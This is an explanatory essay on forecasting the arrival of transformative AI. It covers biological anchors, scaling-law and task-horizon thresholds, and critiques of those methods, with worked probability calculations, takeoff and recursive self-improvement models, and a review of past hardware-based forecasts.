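The lifetime anchor bases its estimate for the training run on how much computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra thought this was much too low, partly because babies are born with abilities that evolution has shaped. She raised it a thousandfold, and then to a median of 10²⁸ after ruling out amounts that companies could already afford. The adjustment looks right so far, since training Grok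 4 took 500 times the unadjusted figure and the model did not transform the economy.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in human DNA, about 750 million. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Its median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

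Cotra tested this idea on a smaller problem. If the idea were right, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex skills quickly, which she took as substantial evidence against the idea. Alexander adds another objection, that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours.

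The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Using a worm as the average is more reasonable than it may seem, because nematodes are so numerous that together they do about as much computation as all living humans.

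*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that it is hard to justify using the evolution anchor as an upper limit, as some people do, because its total covers only the animals' brains. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computing than storing text for a language model.

Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight according to how plausible she found it.

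| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% | 100% |

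The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and Alexander points out that the unadjusted lifetime and evolution figures differ by 17. Training compute would take about 19 years to grow by 13 orders of magnitude if it kept increasing fivefold a year, and about 51 years if it increased 1.8-fold a year, the rate if spending slows sharply.

### Judging a model by its writing

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from May 2023, bases its estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. It estimates how much compute a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its work from a person's. If that work is a scientific paper, a model that passes should be able to do much of what a scientist does.

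Human writing is partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss can never fall below a certain floor. The gap between the loss and the floor shows how much the model's picture of human writing still differs from the real thing. It is also, on average, the amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence. So

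**tokens the judge needs = 2.2 / (loss − floor)**

Suppose the gap is 0.2 nats for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is training compute. Both values are close to those in DeepMind's 2022 scaling study. An ideal judge would need only 11 tokens to identify this model. To go unidentified through a 10,000-token paper, a model would need a gap of 0.00022 nats. Real judges miss most of the evidence and need more text, so a model could go unidentified with a larger gap. The table gives the threshold for three judges. These figures are illustrations, not Epoch AI's results.

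| Judge | Largest gap that still fools the judge | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.00022 nats | 5 × 10⁴³ |
| Needs 10 times as much text | 0.0022 nats | 10³⁷ |
| Needs 100 times as much text | 0.022 nats | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

A tenfold change in either the judge's skill or the length of the paper changes the threshold by almost seven orders of magnitude, or 9.5 years of growth at fivefold per year. The method doesn't require guesses about worms and synapses, but it is just as sensitive to how well people can spot a machine's writing, which researchers have to measure or guess.

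It also relies on a scaling law far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Even the lowest figure in the table is 5,000 times the compute of Grok 4. Published papers leave out most of the failed experiments behind them, so a model might learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research. The estimate could also be too high, because an AI system could transform science while writing nothing like a scientist, just as a chess program that beats everyone is easy to tell from a human player.

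### The length of task that would automate coding

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its threshold on what AI systems can already do. It uses a model, revised in December 2025 and updated since, to estimate the length of the software tasks an AI system would have to complete before it could take over all the coding in AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, explained the approach in an interview on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP.

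The yardstick is METR's time horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length. METR derives it from a curve of roughly this form, fitted to a model's results on timed tasks:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)**

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *s* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR's latest figure for *h* was about 14 hours when Lifland gave the interview. If *s* is 1, a model with that horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.5 hours and 99% on tasks of about eight minutes. A threshold for automated coding therefore has to specify the system's reliability as well as the length of the tasks.

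METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Suppose a model completes 7 out of 10 tasks that each take a person ten hours. Those tasks give a best estimate of 23 hours for its horizon, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 35% to 93%, which corresponds to horizons from 5 to about 140 hours. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and should raise the 16-hour limit. However, timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive, and any plausible threshold for automated coding may lie well above what METR can measure.

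Lifland said that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder would have to be. How much this matters depends on how the horizon grows. His group plots it against effective compute rather than the calendar, because growth in the inputs could slow when investment runs short or speed up when AI helps with research. In the model, each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed fraction *r* of the effective compute that the previous doubling took, measured in orders of magnitude. If the next doubling takes *d* orders of magnitude, then *n* doublings take

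***d*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)**

If *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute. The table starts from 14 hours and uses *d* = 0.5. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| *r* | Orders of magnitude to a month | To a year | To a century | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | Never |
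| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Someone who thinks automated coding requires a century-long horizon expects it to take more compute than someone who thinks a month-long horizon is enough. The difference is five orders of magnitude if *r* is 1, but only one if *r* is 0.8.

Lifland expects *r* to be below 1 because an AI system that is better than people at everything would beat them at tasks of any length. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. He gave this accelerating pattern a 45% chance in the group's original model and 90% in the newer one. He based the pace of the acceleration mainly on his own sense of how hard each jump would be, and partly on fit with past data. Eventual acceleration is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish whether it starts at a horizon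 of two days or two years.

New measurements can correct this method every few months, which is an advantage over the brain-based method. But it covers only automated coding, which is narrower than transformative AI, so the AI Futures Project has to forecast separately how long it would take to automate the rest of AI research and then other work. METR's tasks also suit AI systems better than much real work does, so a horizon measured on those tasks may overstate how close coding is to full automation.

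### Whether the brain says anything about the threshold

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method in an essay, arguing that the brain's computation and the data needs of today's networks are no useful guide to what an unknown future design will need. He compared her to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988, from estimates of the brain's computing power, that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had wrongly assumed that people with that much compute would know how to turn it into intelligence. He also thought the first successful design might lack the properties Cotra was estimating, for example if an important part of it was not a neural network.

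Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and concludes that people will do the same once they can build ships as big as the moon.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method gives a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date of transformative AI. She estimated when someone could afford to build it by brute force, and a cheaper design would only bring the date forward, so the method doesn't require guessing the design. He doubted that developers would actually use brute force. He expected many specialised systems to spread through the economy and improve until some combination of them could automate science.

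This answers the charge that Cotra assumed today's methods would last. But the bound holds only if brute force would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that GPT-style models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further improvements, was a strong contender. Progress since then favours Karnofsky's view, but it isn't a clean test because developers have added reinforcement learning and other methods to the original design.

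An upper bound is also no argument against an early date. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* concedes that people who expect AI soon for other reasons need not change their minds. But the bound can make very late dates harder to defend. Karnofsky had trouble seeing how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 below 25% or above 75%, or the chance by 2100 below a third or above 90%. Those ranges are wide, but they exclude the view, common in 2021, that the subject was not worth thinking about.

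### Objections to the trend

Other critics could accept Cotra's threshold and still reject her date, because they disagree with her about how fast companies will reach it. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much this disagreement matters. They kept the threshold in Epoch AI's Direct Approach but replaced its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a tournament the institute had held in 2022.

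| Source of the inputs | Yearly growth in spending | Median year for transformative AI | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 76% |
| Tournament experts | 6% to 20% | 2052 | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 6% to 11% | 2065 | 53% |

The median moved by 29 years even though the threshold stayed the same. Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

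The organisers' question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with 53% from the model with their own inputs. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65%. Disagreement about those inputs cannot explain such large gaps. The forecasters must also have doubted the threshold, some other part of the model, or that crossing the threshold would cause such rapid growth.

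The blogger nostalgebraist argues that Cotra's result rests on one or two assumptions, despite the detail around them. This objection can apply to both the threshold and the trend. Changing the horizon length alone moves the median threshold from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and the forecast date depends heavily on how fast affordable compute keeps growing.

When Alexander changed Cotra's weights and several of her growth assumptions, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had raised the weights on both the lifetime and evolution anchors, and those two changes partly cancelled out. Someone who became convinced that short horizons were enough would see a much larger shift.

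Yudkowsky also suspected that a model with so many adjustable parts would produce whatever date its author found reasonable. Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050 fit a half-joking law, attributed to Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that people he knew had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less. This defends Cotra against the charge that her method leads automatically to thirty years, but it also shows how much the answer depends on who chooses the inputs. Alexander later concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a date around the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although most of the assumptions that critics attacked have held up.

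### Writing the threshold as a distribution

Since no single figure is credible, a forecaster should write down the probability that each amount of compute would be enough. The units have to include the algorithms, as in "FLOP with 2020 methods", or the threshold will shift as methods improve. If hypothesis *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *Fᵢ*(*C*) is the chance under that hypothesis that *C* FLOP is enough, then

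**chance that *C* is enough = *w*₁*F*₁(*C*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*C*) + …**

The weights should add up to less than 100%, with the remainder assigned to the possibility that none of the hypotheses is right. The table below uses Cotra's medians and weights. For simplicity, it gives every hypothesis a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, although her curves had different shapes.

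| Training compute, with 2020 methods | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 13% |
| 10³³ FLOP | 34% |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 50% |
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 80% |
| 10⁴⁵ FLOP | 89% |

In the table, the chance of transformative AI levels off at 90%, so no amount of compute makes it certain.

The discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* covers some other ways to combine several estimates. One is to average them and give more weight to the precise ones, as a laboratory does with repeated measurements. Six independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2.5, would give an average with a standard deviation of only about 1.0. That would be badly overconfident here, because the anchors are rival theories and most of them depend on the same guess about the brain, so their errors are not independent.

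The right rule also depends on how the hypotheses relate to one another. Suppose two hypotheses each give a 50% chance of achieving transformative AI with a given amount of compute. If they describe independent routes and either is sufficient, the chance of success is 75%. If they describe independent requirements and both are necessary, it is 25%. In the case the formula describes, where they are rival theories about a single threshold and equally likely to be true, it is 50%.

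Cotra thought a 25% share for "none of these" would also be defensible, but she could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Her share covers only thresholds higher than the evolution anchor, and for those she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. Yudkowsky's objection suggests a separate share for unknown designs that need far less compute than any anchor implies. Combining the two shares would hide that they push the date in opposite directions.

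The distribution also has to change as companies train larger models. Cotra gave no probability to amounts below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime distribution and 10% from the short-horizon one.

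Whenever a record training run fails to produce transformative AI, forecasters can convert its compute into 2020 terms and repeat this step. If such runs eventually ruled out the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, the remaining weights would add up to 75%. Dividing each by 0.75 would raise the share for "none of these" from 10% to 13%. Each failure at a low threshold makes it more likely that a higher threshold is correct or that no amount of compute in the table is enough.

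## Turning a trend and a threshold into dated probabilities

A threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP and growth of fivefold a year give a single crossing date. Nobody knows the threshold that precisely, so a forecaster should give a probability for each date instead. The input crosses the threshold by year *t* if the threshold is lower than the level the input reaches in that year. Therefore

**chance of crossing by year *t* = chance that the threshold lies below the projected input in year *t***

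If the threshold is in FLOP with 2020 methods, the input has to be effective compute with 2020 as the base year.

### A worked example

Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster's central estimate of the threshold is 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, but the exponent could easily be off by two, so they give it a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. The example leaves out algorithmic progress for now, and its threshold numbers are only illustrative.

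In five years the exponent of the largest run will be 27 + 5 × 0.7 = 30.5. This is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, and 60% of a bell curve lies below that point. The chance of crossing within five years is therefore 60%. In general,

***F*(*t*) = Φ((*a* + *bt* − *m*) / *s*)**

where *a* is the exponent of the present level, *b* is growth in orders of magnitude a year, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the threshold's exponent. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and any spreadsheet can calculate it.

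### Correcting for what has not happened

The same bell curve gives a 6.7% chance that the threshold is below 10²⁷ FLOP. A company has already trained a model that large, and the event did not follow, so the forecaster should remove that part of the curve and scale up the rest:

**corrected chance = (*F*(*t*) − *F*(0)) / (1 − *F*(0))**

Of 1,000 equally likely worlds, 67 can be ruled out because the event would already have happened in them. The threshold lies between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰·⁵ in 532 of the remaining 933, which gives a 57% chance of the event within five years. If growth were half as fast, the exponent would reach only 28.75 in that time, and the chance, again excluding the 67 worlds, would be 21%.

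| Years from now | Chance of crossing at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year | Chance at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 28% | 10% |
| 5 | 57% | 21% |
| 7 | 82% | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 57% |

The forecaster has to keep making this correction as time passes. Suppose that after two more years training runs have grown as expected and the event still has not happened. The forecaster now removes everything below 10²⁸·⁴, which is 21% of the original curve. The median crossing date moves from 4.5 to 5.1 years after the first forecast. But the chance of a crossing in the *next* five years rises from 57% to 78%, because the input is now closer to where most of the probability lies. So a forecast date that keeps moving back a little is not by itself a sign of a bad method, though it would be worrying if the date moved back by a full year every year.

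### Finding out which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to a calculation to see how much the result changes. The table starts from the 57% result and changes each input somewhat, making an early crossing less or more likely.

| Input | Later crossing | Five-year chance | Earlier crossing | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central threshold | 10³¹ FLOP | 39% | 10²⁹ FLOP | 73% |
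| Growth per year | 0.5 | 36% | 0.9 | 76% |
| Largest run so far | 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP | 48% | 10²⁷·⁵ FLOP | 66% |
| All three | | 15% | | 91% |

None of the three changes is extreme. The present level is uncertain because nobody has published a reliable figure for a record training run since Grok 4, although it should be the easiest of the three to establish. A threefold error in that level changes the resulting probability by nine percentage points.

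The last row shows why correlation between errors matters. Over five years, the changes are 1, 1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude. If they were independent, they would usually cancel in part, and their combined size would be √(1² + 1² + 0.5²), or 1.5. If one cause, such as an investment slump, pushed them all the same way, they would add up to 2.5.

Algorithmic progress affects the forecast more than anything in the table. If methods improved threefold a year, the growth rate would rise from 0.7 to about 1.2, and the five-year chance from 57% to 92%. A forecaster who leaves it out is assuming that methods stop improving today.

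Doubling the bell curve's standard deviation to 4 lowers the chance from 57% to 42%. The wider curve puts more probability on very high thresholds, and more on very low ones that training runs have already ruled out.

The growth rate needs a probability distribution too. Suppose there is a one in three chance that growth has halved for good. The chance of the event within five years is then two thirds of 57% (steady growth) plus one third of 21% (halved growth), or 45%. The possible slowdown has a more serious effect on later years, raising the chance that the event still hasn't happened after ten years from 2% to 16%. Using a single growth rate therefore greatly understates the chance of a long wait.

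### From the crossing to the event

Even a perfect forecast of the crossing date would not date the event, because engineers may need time to turn enough compute into a working system, and companies then have to put it to use. The forecasts in the *Takeoff speeds report* by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concern tasks that AI could "readily" do, meaning that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. Actual adoption may take much longer. Delays may also shrink as systems improve, in which case AI's impact would grow faster than its abilities.

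Suppose the delay in the worked example is two years. The event can then happen within five years only if a run crosses the threshold within three. The event's absence so far is also weaker evidence, because a run that finished last year has not had time to show its effects. Only runs at least two years old count, and the largest of those used 10²⁵·⁶ FLOP. Ruling out thresholds below that removes just 1.4% of the curve. The chance of the event within five years is 32%, and there is a 5% chance that a run has already crossed the threshold.

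The project might also fail no matter how much compute it uses. In her biological anchors report, Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all of her hypotheses being wrong. Reserving 10% for the case that no amount of compute is enough reduces the 32% probability to 28%.

People may also choose not to build or use the system. If there is a 20% chance that companies or governments would hold it back past the fifth year, the final probability is 23%, less than half the 57% chance of crossing the threshold.

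The last adjustment can lead to double counting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancelled data centres slow the growth of compute, so they belong in the growth rate, whereas a law against using a finished system belongs in the probability that crossing the threshold leads to the event. A forecaster who lowers both numbers because of the same political mood will get a final probability that is too low.

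### Multiplying many necessary steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took this kind of reasoning much further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read this as also requiring large-scale use. They listed ten things that would have to go right for that to happen by 2043.

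| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
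| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Both men took AI seriously. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and both expected the chances to be much higher after 2043.

Multiplying the probabilities of any ten uncertain steps will give a small number. Ten steps of 58% each give about 0.4%, and ten of 68% give 2.1%, so a bias of ten percentage points in every estimate changes the result about fivefold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that their method was almost bound to give low odds, but argued that their steps were general enough to cover different routes to AGI and that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today. They also raised their estimates of the risks of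 war and regulation, because governments in that world would have more reason to act.

The defence is right that the probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, provided each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But such probabilities are hard to estimate, because people tend to underrate how much one success raises the chance of the next. Five steps with a 40% chance each multiply to about 1%, which is almost exactly the product of the paper's first five. Now suppose that all five depend on whether the problem is easy or hard. There is a 40% chance that it is easy, in which case each step succeeds 85% of the time, and a 60% chance that it is hard, in which case each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step alone still has a 40% chance, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.4 × 0.85⁵ + 0.6 × 0.1⁵, or about 18%.

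Two of the paper's steps share a cause of this sort, because the running cost and the number of chips both depend on how much computation it takes to match a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. Using the more common estimate of 10¹⁵, *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that rented chips could already run the equivalent of a brain for about $10 an hour. At the same rental price, the higher estimates come to between $1 million and $10 million an hour. Someone who accepts the lower estimate might raise the probabilities of the two steps from 16% and 46% to 90% each. That one change of belief would raise the total elevenfold, from 0.4% to 4.4%.

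The chance of avoiding a derailment also depends on how long the technical work takes. Multiplying the probabilities of the last five steps gives a 38% chance over about twenty years. If the work took only ten years and the yearly risk were constant, the chance would be 61%. The risk may not be constant, though, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to rise as AGI gets closer.

The paper's definition also requires more than many forecasts of transformative AI do. Software that automated science might count as transformative before anyone had cheap robots. Dropping the requirement for cheap robots raises the 4.4% estimate to 7.3%. So a reader could disagree with the paper on a central point, relax its definition and still end up slightly below the judges' range. The 0.4% looks much too confident, but the list of steps is a useful check on forecasts based on compute, which often ignore war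 and regulation.

### When AI speeds up its own inputs

The worked example assumes that AI doesn't affect the growth trend. If AI systems help design chips and write better training software, or earn the money for larger training runs, the trend will get steeper as it approaches the threshold. Davidson (2023) built an economic model of this process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

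He started with two levels of AI. One can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and the other can do all of them. The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train the second as the first. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for it was thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. "Extrapolating heroically" from data on brain size and IQ, he got about two.

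He then asked how fast the largest training run would cross the gap. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders would take eight years. Modelling the obstacles to investment more carefully raised the estimate to twelve years, and allowing AI to do part of the work lowered it to five.

The model represents that help with a standard formula from growth economics. When AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by the factor 1/(1 − *x*) given earlier. Companies can also run far more AI workers than there were people doing those tasks, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Under Davidson's guess about how strong that bottleneck is, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half of the tasks multiplies output by two to eight. Davidson applied the same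 reasoning to research.

To allow for his uncertainty, he ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The table gives the median doubling times in those runs at different points before AI could do everything.

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Quality of software | Computing per dollar | World output |
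|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Someone who measured the trend ten years before the end and extended it would miss most of the acceleration. Every quantity in the model grows continuously, but about 90% of the rise in software's growth rate shown in the table comes between two years and one year before the end.

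The median time from 20% to 100% automation was three years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors forecast gave with the same distribution of thresholds. There was a 10% chance of full automation by 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100. When Davidson lowered the median threshold from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033.

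Feedback makes the forecast date less sensitive to the threshold. Davidson compared thresholds of 10³³ and 10³⁹ FLOP, with a wider gap for the higher one. The change from the lower to the higher delayed the date by 19 years in the biological anchors model but by only 12 in his own, because growth in his model is faster by the time the input gets that high.

He assumed that fast growth of investment in one area of AI usually comes with fast growth in the others, though he thought he had overstated this correlation and made extreme outcomes too likely. To account for transformative AI not having arrived, he threw out any simulation in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, and drew new inputs. He left the threshold as it was because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the lack of transformative AI, and adjusting it again would have counted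 the same evidence twice.

### Weaknesses of the model

Davidson lists many limitations of his model. It has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, so its figures for world output are probably too high, and it leaves out training data. Investment speeds up abruptly when AI can automate 6% of tasks, because he needed some rule for when investors would "wake up". He corrected for some of these limitations by judgement in his personal estimate, which kept the median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. He widened it partly because he gave a probability of about 6% to a substantial jump in AI progress near the human level.

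A further problem is that the model spaces the milestones below 20% in proportion to the gap between the requirements for 20% of tasks and for the hardest tasks. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ and keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. As a result, investors in the model increase their spending earlier, and progress speeds up earlier too.

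This affects one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a fixed threshold a slower takeoff means an *earlier* arrival. That follows if only the gap changes, because AI that becomes useful sooner has longer to help. But whatever slows the takeoff may also make AI less helpful. If good training data for difficult work were scarce, for example, progress between 20% and 100% would be slow, and AI might contribute less to research throughout.

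Some of Davidson's inputs have needed revising since 2023. The mechanism is more useful than the dates, and researchers can now start to use data to estimate how strong the feedback is.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, calls an acceleration in AI progress *self-sustaining* if it continues with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

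Their condition is that the following product exceeds 1:

**return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress**

Points are measured on Epoch AI's capability score. For the return to research, they divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assumed that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points added by a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point makes AI research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

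To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%, so the loop falls short of the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value would be even lower. They also think the true value has been rising.

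Nine per cent a point corresponds to a product of a little under 0.6, which is below the limit. In a steady state, each improvement would lead to another almost 0.6 times as large, and so on. The total would be finite, but more than twice the original improvement. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself.

However, this conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI informally estimates, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would raise the required gain again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026),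 two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that so far takes only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The acceleration might also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most of the economy unchanged.

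A forecaster can include feedback as one more scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If growth in the worked example triples after two years, the chance of a crossing within five years becomes 99%. Giving this scenario a weight of 20% raises the overall chance from 57% to 65%, and a weight of 8% raises it to 60%. The two-year delay between crossing and event lowered the chance by considerably more than either weight raises it.

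### Deciding when to prepare

A government or company that has a probability still needs to know whether it is high enough to act on. Let *p* be the chance of the event, *C* the cost of preparing and *L* the loss that preparing would avoid. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pL*, while preparing costs *C* whatever happens. It is therefore worth preparing if

***p* > *C* / *L***

Suppose that preparations cost $1 billion and would avoid $10 billion of harm if transformative AI arrived within five years. The government should prepare if the chance of arrival in that period is above 10%. The worked example, which allowed for delay, failure and restraint, gave a chance of 23%, or about 11% if growth in compute halves. Preparing is worthwhile in both cases, so officials don't have to resolve the disagreement about growth first. They would have to if preparations cost $2 billion, because the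 threshold would then be 20%.

At 23%, the event will probably not happen within the five years, and critics will then say that the government wasted the money. But the spending is no more a mistake than insuring a house that doesn't burn down. Cheaper measures are justified at much lower probabilities. An emergency plan that costs $10 million and avoids the same loss is worth having at any probability above 0.1%.

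*L* includes only harm that the preparations would be ready in time to prevent. If they take three years, they cannot help with an event in the first three years, which has about an 8% chance in the example. That leaves about 15% for the fourth and fifth years, still above the 10% bar. Waiting a year for better evidence would leave the government unprotected in the fourth year, when the event has about a 6% chance, and the expected cost would be roughly $600 million. Waiting would make sense only if there were a better than 60% chance that the government would decide, after seeing the new evidence, not to spend the $1 billion at all.

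## How such forecasts have turned out

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score a forecast of its date. But forecasters first projected spending, chip prices and training compute years ago, and those projections can now be checked. The dates given in some much older forecasts have also passed.

### Early forecasts from hardware

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would store around 10⁹ bits. He thought they would then imitate people so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of spotting the machine after five minutes. The storage figure is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a home computer in 2000. Convincing conversation came about twenty years after that, with large language models.

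Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 turned out similarly. He put the brain at about 10¹³ calculations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match that before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. The supercomputer arrived on time, and by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 matched the figure too, but neither machine could think like a person.

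Ray Kurzweil's record on hardware is more mixed. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and graphics cards reached that speed in 2008. He also predicted that a $4,000 computer would do 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2019, matching his estimate for the brain. That prediction was too high by a factor of at least 30. He expected machines to pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029, so that forecast is still open.

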